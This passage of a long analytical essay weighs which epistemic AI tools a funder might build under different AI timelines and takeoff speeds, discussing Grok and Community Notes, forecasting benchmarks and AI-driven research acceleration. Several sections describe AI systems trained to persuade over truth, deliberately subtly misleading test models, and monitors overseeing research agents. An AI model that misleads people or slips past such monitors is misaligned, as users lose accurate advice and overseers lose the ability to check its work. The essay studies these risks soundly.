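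Much of this use may also be shallow. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, of which 17.8% were requests to verify something. About 77% of the users appeared only once, but some of them will have asked again outside the sample, so the share who tried Grok and gave up is smaller. The typical reply had 44 views, so few people besides the person who asked saw it. A Community Note appears under the post for everyone to see, but the typical helpful note took 21 hours to arrive. People typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it appeared, and Grok answered within minutes.

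Wack and Warren collected 47,899 "is this true" requests, a tenth of those that users sent Grok in January and February 2026. Their main analysis covers the 29,294 queried posts that were still online and were not replies. Only 3.3% of these carried a visible Community Note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true, so about half of what people doubted may have been accurate. Community Notes can't display a confirmation that a post is true. The main check on Grok's verdicts came from another AI, Perplexity, which agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones in a sample. Only about 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most users had little to check.

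Grok, the fast tool, may also be weakening Community Notes, the slow one. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection. A projection from three months of data can't rule out other causes, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts that attracted more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note. Both findings could be true if volunteers are losing interest in Community Notes as a whole, rather than avoiding posts that Grok has already answered questions about. In that case, people would be moving from a system whose data and code anyone can inspect to one they mostly have to trust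 without being able to check.

Public tools can spread in under ten years if the owner of a large platform wants them to. A funder without a platform has to persuade such an owner or accept slower growth. Working out rules that opposing sides could live with, and finding people to apply them, did take years. Grok skipped that work, and its partisan reception suggests that it is still needed.

### Tools whose answers nobody can check

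Forethought attributes the rapid progress of coding assistants partly to good access to ground truth, since developers can easily see whether a program works. Tools for moral and conceptual reasoning lack this access. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, published the complaint that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and that the same theories keep returning after supposedly being refuted.

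Forethought thinks most tools can become somewhat useful without solving this problem, by relying on the underlying model's general good judgment. The problem matters once developers try to make a tool excellent, because they then have to decide what counts as better.

In a common method of training chatbots, the model writes two answers, a person picks the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. This works well when the person can spot mistakes. But suppose the question is whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical copies of a digital mind. One answer identifies a real difficulty and leaves it unresolved. The other resolves everything elegantly, but only by changing the meaning of "identical" halfway through. A rater who misses the change will probably prefer the second answer. Thousands of such choices train the model to make arguments that raters find satisfying,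 including bad ones whose flaws they can't see.

Forethought fears that training on human approval could easily optimise for persuasiveness instead of truth. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people push hard to raise it. Finnveden argues that it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true.

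Forethought calls the result epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone detecting it. This can happen even if the tool isn't hostile or seeking power. The harm could be enormous if people acted on its advice, for example by handing the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or by mistreating ones that are. Using a second AI to grade the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to know that the second AI's errors shrink as the process continues.

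Finnveden would test methods on forecasts of one to twelve months, since longer-range forecasts are nearly uncheckable during training, and hopes that methods proven on checkable questions will carry over to uncheckable ones. Some experiments would look for the kinds of argument that tend to lead people to accurate forecasts. In others, a team would deliberately make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people taking its advice noticed. If they didn't, nobody should trust similar advice on questions whose answers can't be checked. These experiments are slow because researchers need human participants and have to wait for the forecast events, unless they have models that know nothing of the recent past.

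Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste an astronomical amount of value if wrong philosophical ideas guided it. He describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions for which they have no established method. Developers can teach an AI to do mathematics because they know what a proof is, but they have no comparable account of good philosophical reasoning. Finding one is the task of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that this seems to need at least some kind of breakthrough that shows the right way to deliberate about values so convincingly that everyone ends up agreeing.

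He also expects that AI may improve unevenly. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to hands, which image generators often drew with extra fingers when they were already good at nearly everything else. If philosophy lags, AI could give people the power to remake the world well before it could help them decide what to do with that power.

Image generators have mostly learned to draw hands, but flaws in moral arguments may be harder to fix. Anyone can count fingers, so developers could see the fault and tell when they had fixed it, whereas a flaw in a moral argument can go unnoticed for centuries.

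Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It points out that philosophy requires no laboratory, so AI could work through it quickly, and that superintelligent AI might find clever ways to make AI good at it. Humans also presumably know some philosophical truths, and AI could plausibly imitate whatever lets humans know them. Forethought describes a future in which upgraded versions of today's models make competent philosophical decisions without having solved every question.

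Much of the disagreement is about whether imitating human philosophers would be good enough. Imitation would reproduce their disagreements and leave open which of them to imitate. Someone content with decisions as wise as those of a thoughtful, well-informed person can accept this, but it isn't good enough if Wei Dai is right that a wrong idea in a powerful system could waste most of the future.

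His argument supports the long-timeline ranking less firmly than it seems to. Ten or fifteen years would give researchers time to run experiments like Finnveden's. But philosophers have sought agreement for more than two thousand years, so the extra time would improve the chance of a breakthrough by 2038 without making one likely.

### Leaving the work to later AI

If AI will soon be able to build these tools itself, a funder might do better to save the money and wait. The case for waiting is stronger on a long timeline, because models will improve a lot in ten years and a tool built now could be a clumsy version of one that costs almost nothing in 2035. Forethought expects automated research to let anyone with enough computing power build strong tools quickly.

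It replies that some of the necessary work, such as building trust and collecting data, runs at human speed. The data might be a large set of people's judgements about what a wise decision looks like, or recordings of researchers talking a problem through. More AI labour may not speed up this collection in proportion. A research group that wants ten years of its own discussions to train on in 2036 has to start recording now.

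Some tools in the slow category are easier to speed up. A capable AI in 2035 could read old newspapers and work out in an afternoon how often each columnist had been right, so the public reliability record in the invented example might not need years to build up. But sceptics could reasonably ask whether the record's makers had chosen the claims with the results in mind. A record that published its verdicts before the outcomes were known would be harder to dismiss, and its users would have seen for themselves when it was right and when it was wrong.

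Even on a long timeline, good advice may come after the problems it is meant for, since AI could still be much better at engineering than at ethics. A sensible compromise for a funder with ten years is to start on the data and the public record now and put off most of the expensive software until better models make it cheap to build.

### Early trust in the wrong tool

Starting early could also backfire if the funder's first tool is mediocre and people never leave it. Forethought accepts that its advice to get early versions into use is, in theory, in tension with its worry about trust lock-in. But it isn't convinced that developing a tool sooner makes a bad lock-in any more likely, because some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. If the people most worried about misplaced trust hold back, they may leave that advantage to people who worry less.

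Grok is an example, since X's users would still have relied on a chatbot in 2025 if careful builders had waited. But this argument justifies moving early only for builders whose tool is better than whatever would otherwise come first. Nearly every builder believes theirs is, so that belief needs some outside test.

Forethought proposes open and auditable systems as a safeguard, so that outsiders can inspect how they work, measure how they behave, and use the evidence to settle disputes about their trustworthiness. Organisations with good motives but little money could concentrate on publishing evaluations of these systems, since this may cost less than building rival tools.

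Because X publishes the data and code for Community Notes, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could recalculate note scores and show that the share of notes reaching the public was falling. Researchers studying Grok could only collect its replies and compare them with other people's judgements. But the ban on displaying notes that confirm a post is still in force, even though it is public too. People can learn from an audit that a tool is failing, but someone then has to be able to change the tool, as Wikipedia's editors could, or its users have to be willing to leave.

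Early adoption is riskier for moral and conceptual tools, because nobody yet knows what an audit of them should measure. Forethought worries that people may adopt them too easily, before anyone can tell whether they help. A funder with ten years could start recruiting users for a claim checker in the first year. With a moral adviser, the funder would first run experiments for several years on how people come to accept bad arguments, and would launch the adviser publicly only once there was a test it could fail.

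## How the speed of takeoff changes the ranking

A funder who knew exactly when AI would take over AI research would know how long there is to prepare, but not how long the critical period that follows would last. In a six-month takeoff, a claim checker launched on the first day will still have few readers at the end. In a four-year takeoff, AI workers might build one in weeks, and the public would have years to get used to it.

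Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, separates the question of when advanced AI arrives from how fast progress goes afterward in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in each calendar year afterward.

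People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve its own software until it was vastly superhuman, within months. Physical technology would change little during that time, and then centuries' worth of inventions would arrive in months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI would improve itself more gradually, because machines would first have to take over the physical side of AI development, such as making chips. The world would still become unrecognisable, but over several years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because they think automating science would speed it up only modestly or merely maintain its pace.

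All of these people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still want different tools. Some of their disagreement also comes from defining AGI differently. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

### In a slow takeoff, AI does much of the building

In 2024, the main obstacle to building a good epistemic tool was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, according to Forethought, it was increasingly the work of developing the tool. Existing models could already support many useful tools that nobody had built, although better models would still improve those tools.

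As AI takes over more of the research and programming, the obstacle shifts again, this time to compute, the processing power that AI runs on. A funder can then buy development effort by buying compute, which AI workers need for reasoning, experiments and perhaps training specialised models. A charity that could once have hired ten good programmers might be outbid for compute by a company with a thousand times its budget.

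However much compute is available, people still have to start using the tool and come to trust it, and developers still need ground truth to make it excellent. They can pay human experts to judge its answers, but Forethought expects this to become disproportionately expensive as AI does more of the other work. Suppose a project spends $900,000 on software and $100,000 on human judges. If AI cuts the software bill to $10,000, the judges' share of the total cost rises from 10% to 91%.

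Forethought thinks this shift happens whether AI does all the research or merely makes human researchers much more productive. It affects the example tools differently:

- Forecasting systems have the easiest path. Events show which forecasts were right, investors already want the product, and a good record attracts users. Compute is likely to be the main limit.
- Claim checkers currently depend on editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. Automation weakens that advantage, because careless or dishonest builders can buy compute too. This makes it more urgent to get a trustworthy claim checker into use early.
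- Tools for moral and conceptual reasoning still lack ground truth, so extra compute could make them more persuasive without making them more accurate.

Much of the useful work before a slow takeoff is therefore preparation. Forethought recommends persuading AI companies, governments and large funders to set aside compute for epistemic tools, and helping these groups learn to tell good designs from bad. It also recommends collecting the data that takes people a long time to produce and working out how to evaluate tools whose answers are hard to check.

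Researchers could also prepare by designing training processes that can generate their own data later. In self-play, for example, a system learns by competing against copies of itself. Forethought thinks models might improve a great deal through the right self-play process before they are capable of inventing it. A researcher who designed one in 2026 could hand it to the first organisation with enough compute to run it. The designer would need good reason to think that true claims tended to win, because otherwise the system could learn to win arguments without getting closer to the truth.

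Preparation can be worth more than a finished product. In an example with invented figures, a finance ministry wants an AI adviser on AI policy. Human programmers would need 12 months to write the software, while AI workers would need one. Experts would need 10 months to supply the judgements used to test its advice. Officials would need 8 months of use before they trusted it. Each step starts when the previous one ends.

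| What is ready when the takeoff begins | Months until officials trust the adviser | Months of trusted use in a 36-month takeoff | Months of trusted use in a 6-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Software | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Test data | 9 | 27 | 0 |
| Software and test data | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| An adviser that officials already trust | 0 | 36 | 6 |

In the slow takeoff, writing the software in advance takes a year of programmers' time and gains the ministry one month of use, while collecting the test data in advance gains it ten. Early products are still valuable, because an adviser that officials already trust is still the best thing to have. But if the ministry can't fund everything, the software is the part to leave until later.

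Forethought argues that waiting until the software is trivially cheap could still be a mistake, because the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot.

### In a fast takeoff, only tools already in use are much help

In the six-month takeoff, the ministry gets nothing from its software or its test data, because the takeoff ends before officials have learned to trust the adviser. This result depends heavily on trust taking eight months to build. If a crisis pushed officials to trust a new adviser within two months, the ministry with test data ready would have a trusted adviser after three months and another three months to use it. A funder who expects leaders to adopt tools quickly in an emergency has less reason to hurry products into use beforehand.

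Tools built outside the AI companies have a further disadvantage, because the companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the companies also run their models with roughly 10,000 times the compute that ordinary users have.

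The delay in getting new models matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose an outside toolmaker always gets a model three months after the company does. At twice the historical pace of progress, its tool would be behind by what used to be six months of progress. At ten times the historical pace, it would be behind by two and a half years' worth. A board using the tool to decide whether to trust the company's newest model would be relying on a far weaker one.

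People inside the companies will also need help knowing what their own AI is doing. In August 2026, around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. Each week, automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records of their work for further review and passed about 50 of the most serious to a person. Anthropic built those monitors to catch dangerous behaviour, not to check whether research conclusions were true. Staff who can read so little of the agents' work will also need a way to check what the agents report about it. In a fast takeoff, a claim checker for a few hundred employees could therefore matter more than one for a hundred million readers.

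If the company builds its internal tool on its own newest model and that model is misaligned, the advice will be worst when the board most needs it to be right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger, that a company with only a small technical lead could gain a very large lead in power during a rapid acceleration. A funder who helps only the leading company reason better might make this worse.

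One way to limit both risks is to give the tools to people who are inside the company but don't answer to it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to host third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Evaluators with a trusted tool and access to the company's models would not have to rely on a public model that was months behind. They would need to bring the tool with them, because they would have no time to develop one during a fast takeoff.

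### The four combinations

In the table below, early arrival means that AI automates AI research within two or three years, and late arrival means that it does so in the mid-2030s or later.

| Arrival | Takeoff | Tools that gain most | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fast | Forecasting systems and strategic-analysis assistants already in use inside AI companies | Nobody has time to build new tools or learn to trust them, and public systems have had no time to grow |
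| Early | Slow | Benchmarks and dated data sets, followed by claim-checking tools | AI workers can write the software during the takeoff if they have data and tests, and the public has time to adopt it |
| Late | Fast | Claim-checking tools and reliability records with many years of use, along with forecasting and strategic tools that leaders already trust | Public systems can mature before the takeoff, but nobody can finish them during it |
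| Late | Slow | Tools for moral and conceptual reasoning, along with the benchmarks and data behind them | Researchers have years to find out how to test such tools, and AI workers can then improve them |

An early arrival favours tools for a few decision-makers mainly when the takeoff is fast. If AI automates research in 2028 and the takeoff then lasts five years, a public claim checker could still reach many people while the important decisions were open. Even with a late arrival, preparing without releasing tools isn't enough. If the takeoff starts in 2038 and lasts four months, a funder who spent ten years collecting excellent test data but never released a tool will have helped very little.

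If takeoff is slow, a funder would do well to start with data and tests, whatever the arrival date. If takeoff is fast, the funder needs working tools with real users, and the arrival date mostly affects whether those users can include the public.

Moral and conceptual tools are in a weak position in both fast cases. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first at narrow tasks that are easy to verify, such as programming, games and mathematics. Wei Dai worries about this kind of uneven progress.

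### Does a late arrival mean a slow takeoff?

If late arrivals always brought slow takeoffs and early arrivals fast ones, two of the four rows would drop out and the date alone would nearly determine the ranking. The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor think longer timelines do make a slower takeoff likely, and they give two reasons in Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026).

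AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips, or helping factories make more of them. A team can test new software in days, but a chip factory takes years to build. MacAskill and Taylor expect AI to automate the quicker kinds of improvement earlier, so a takeoff in 2027 would run mostly on better software, while one in 2045 would depend more on making chips.

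Their other reason is that if each step up in intelligence is hard, expensive or slow to achieve, AI takes longer both to match human researchers and to get far beyond them. If AI still can't automate research in 2035, that would be a reason to suspect that the later steps will be hard too. Cotra agrees that slower takeoffs probably go with longer timelines.

These reasons make the link likely but don't guarantee it. A formula that Cunningham and colleagues use to make a different point shows how it could fail. Recent work suggests that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, although researchers often assume that better algorithms multiply the value of whatever compute a company has. In an extreme version of this finding, Cunningham and colleagues set capability at C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for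 training. Better algorithms then raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them.

A and T both start at 10, so capability is 100. In 2028 AI takes over research and quickly raises A to 1,000, but capability stays at 100 because compute is still 10. When the company doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 400. Further progress requires more chips, so takeoff is slow even though AI arrives early.

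Now suppose researchers run out of good ideas, so A stays at 10 until 2038, while companies keep buying chips until T reaches 1,000. Capability is then 10,000. That year, someone finds the missing idea, AI takes over research, and A rises to 1,000. Capability jumps a hundredfold to 1,000,000 with no new chips, so AI arrives late and takeoff is fast.

A deliberate slowdown could have the same effect. If in 2027 governments banned companies from handing research over to AI, then lifted the ban in 2035, and data centres kept growing in the meantime, the AI researchers of 2035 would start with far more compute than those of 2027. Opposition to data centres would have the opposite effect, because a shortage of compute could delay AI's arrival and slow the progress that followed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects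 in the first three months of 2026.

A late, fast takeoff is a problem for funders who expect long timelines and plan to put off expensive software until AI can write it cheaply. They can wait for better models, but waiting until the takeoff itself would be unsafe.

### Evidence on how fast a takeoff would be

Anthropic's measurements of its own research are the most detailed any company has published. They use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work AI does with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

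According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Anthropic was therefore using its own models to measure how much it relied on Claude. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

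Even a correct estimate of this kind would not settle the speed of takeoff. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reported that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Some people would let AI do the reviewing too, a decision that depends as much on trust in the AI as on its ability.

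METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which describes how fast its models improve, not how much of the work AI does. The main published evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The 1.9 estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The benchmarks mostly have clear answers, so the same acceleration may not apply to messier work. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which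 would make the later pace look faster (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Anthropic's own estimates were lower until recently:

- In August, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
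- In September, the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.
- The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, Infobae explained.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

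A doubling of the pace is strong evidence that AI already helps to build AI. It is weaker evidence of a fast takeoff, which would require each improvement to help produce the next one quickly enough to keep progress accelerating, even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They estimate how close AI is to this point by multiplying three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1. The first is the return on research, or how much faster algorithms improve as research effort grows. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how many points a model gains on Epoch's index when its training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5. The third is how much each extra point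 increases research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, that increase would have to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the same models would have made engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, so the actual figure was probably below 9%.

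But they also expect the return to rise as models improve. By October, Anthropic employees reported gains of about twelve times with the newest internal model, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models were less than about five points apart, a real doubling would clear the 15% threshold. METR treated the October reports as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

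Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But better algorithms may need more compute for training and experiments, the easiest improvements may soon run out, and some progress may depend on new data. METR saw no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in the conclusion. Where recent progress has surprised people, it has been faster than they expected. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

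Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more: ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would nearly double progress, AI workers could supply the extra labour and takeoff could be fast. A funder would then want leaders to have tools soon. If managers answered that extra researchers would mostly wait for compute, the supply of chips and data centres would limit the speed of takeoff, and the case for starting with data and tests would be stronger.

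## Whether better models will make today's tools obsolete

Whatever the speed of takeoff, a funder who pays for working tools now may find that the next general model does the same job without them. Most epistemic AI tools are software wrapped around a language model. If a forecasting tool costs $2 million to build in 2027 and the chatbots of 2028 forecast as well on their own, nobody will need the tool.

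Finnveden expects a lot of work on epistemic tools to stop mattering after a couple of years. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he therefore recommends durable work on problems that more compute alone wouldn't solve by default and that industry doesn't already have strong reasons to put huge effort into.

The compute test is based on the "bitter lesson", a phrase from an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. AI researchers have repeatedly written their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This helped for a while, but as computers became faster, methods that relied on search or learning overtook them. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed to imitate how masters think.

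The same could happen in forecasting. Suppose a programmer writes forty rules for predicting elections, such as how far to discount an early poll. The rules would help a weak model, but a stronger model that has practised on a million past questions will have learned most of them, along with exceptions the programmer never thought of. A program that writes and marks those questions stays useful, because a stronger model with more compute can practise on more of them.

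The industry test rules out work that companies will do better. They badly want to train models on AI-written text and to build agents that can work for longer and use software made for people. Both would make AI a better forecaster, so Finnveden sees little reason for a small project to work on them. He suggests staying in close touch with the people who do this work, so that the project can plan around their advances and use their unreleased prototypes.

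### When a temporary lead is enough

These tests matter most to people who expect AI late. A tool that ordinary chatbots overtake in 2028 is no use to someone preparing for decisions in 2035, but it can still help with decisions in 2027, which is why Forethought defends building short-lived scaffolding for the critical period.

Under that defence, a tool's lead of d months over what a general model can do alone matters only when the decisions the tool is supposed to inform are made during those months.

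Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of d for forecasting. It compares bots, or automated forecasters, in a tournament that Metaculus ran in autumn 2025. The five best bots with scaffolding beat a bot that ran the same model without it by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale of accuracy relative to other entrants. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress. The full range is about six to twelve months, and the low end matches the six-month lag of general chatbots that Astral Codex Ten reported.

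Suppose a team releases a forecasting tool on 1 July 2027 and never updates it. In one case, a government makes its main decisions about AI research between January and August 2028, and in the other, between January and August 2034.

| Length of the lead | Lead ends | Useful months if decisions come in 2028 | Useful months if decisions come in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 January 2028 | 0 | 0 |
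| 9 months | 1 April 2028 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 months | 1 July 2028 | 6 | 0 |

For the 2034 decisions, the lead would have to last more than six and a half years. Even for the 2028 decisions, a few months could change the result. If publicly available models began to improve twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, they would make nine months of ordinary progress in four and a half months, and the lead would end in mid-November 2027, before the 2028 decisions began.

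With a later release, on 1 January 2028, a nine-month lead would cover all eight months of decisions. But officials might need eight months to trust the tool, as in the finance ministry example, and by then the decisions would be over. With the July release, they would trust it from March 2028 and have one month to use it before the chatbots caught up.

The team can avoid this problem by rebuilding the tool on each new model. Officials then keep a tool they know, which stays ahead through the summer and gives them six months of trusted use. But the funder has to pay for a permanent team, and in the 2034 case that would mean years of salaries before the tool mattered, so starting around 2032 would be cheaper. The plan also assumes that scaffolding will keep improving each new model's results, and forecasting offers the best test of that assumption.

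### What happened to the forecasting systems of 2024

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because some questions are easier than others.

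In 2024 language models needed a lot of help to forecast well. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for relevant news, gave models extra training in forecasting and combined several of their answers. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecast of a human crowd. The best model without these aids, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, so the system closed about half of the gap with the crowd. It nearly matched the crowd on sport but fell well behind on the environment and energy.

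The same year, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, took the median forecast of twelve models on 31 questions. It scored 0.20 and the human crowd scored 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few questions, only a large difference would have been significant.

General models then caught up with much of this work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark it keeps supplying with questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the institute generates the rest from databases. *Foresight Arena* (2026), in a survey of published scores, reports 2024 results of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.122 for the best model, which had seen the crowd's forecast (lower is better). By October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters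 scored 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute's own test runs give models no news and don't average several forecasts. Even so, the typical member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

Metaculus has compared bots with its Pros, people it picks for their forecasting records. It also enters its own simple bots, which search the news, use one prompt of about thirty lines, forecast five times and submit a combined answer. The table draws on Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* analysis.

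| Tournament | Score of the best bots, as a team, against the Pros | Place of the best one-prompt bot |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 4th |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 6th |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 1st |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | No comparison | 14th of 134 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | 18th of 173 |

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. If the Pros gave that outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 69%.

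Until mid-2025, a better model could do almost everything that elaborate software did. OpenAI's o1 model won the tournament at the start of that year with one prompt. A funder who had paid for a sophisticated forecasting system in early 2024 would have seen hobbyists match it within about a year by switching models.

Then scaffolding became valuable again. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey used a leading model, so the software around it set their bots apart. In that season's tournament, the only one of Metaculus's own bots in the top ten was a modified one that could direct its own searches. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. Metaculus thinks models have become much better at using forecasting software. But some of the fall is probably because Metaculus leaves its bots unchanged for the season while other people update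 theirs. Its best bot ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outsiders who answered the survey used GPT-5.4.

The bots have kept pace with the Pros since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team a score of −0.26 against the Pros, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Individual Pros still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone together.

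In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top-ranked system, from Cassi AI, uses scaffolding. The institute last collected human forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them. In April Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had reported a clear human lead on the market questions, where humans scored 0.039 and the best AI scored 0.059 (lower is better). Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result.

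*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more awkward objection. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had scored worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none of them, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price. So a good score on these questions may show little more than that a forecaster stayed close to the price. The Metaculus comparison is stronger evidence because the bots never saw the Pros' forecasts, but in spring it included only 99 questions.

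### Which parts became obsolete

Elaborate prompts have often performed poorly. Metaculus used an automated process to improve a prompt until its forecasts matched the human crowd's more closely, but in a live tournament it scored lower than the ordinary prompt, averaging 2.76 points per question against 4.71. Prompts built around "Bayesian" reasoning, a formal way of revising probabilities, did worse than others in two rounds of tests. Prompting never made an older model perform as well as a leading one.

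The three main parts of the 2024 system have held up better. Bots still need to search for news, because no model knows what happened after its training ended. In one live test, removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. Averaging several forecasts has lasted too, and 86% of prize winners in autumn 2025 used it. Extra training can bring a small, cheap model close to an older leading one, though no model trained this way has matched the best models of its time. A separate correction for bots' habitual over- or underconfidence improved their scores by about 0.016.

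Most of what lasted fits the bitter lesson, since it either brings in information the model lacks or uses more compute. Prize winners called a model about 28 times per question, and the others about 7 times. Base rates are an exception. Human forecasters learn to start from the base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past. Of the fifteen best bot makers, 40% calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. But these figures come from a survey of 39 people, and what good bots have in common may not be what makes them good.

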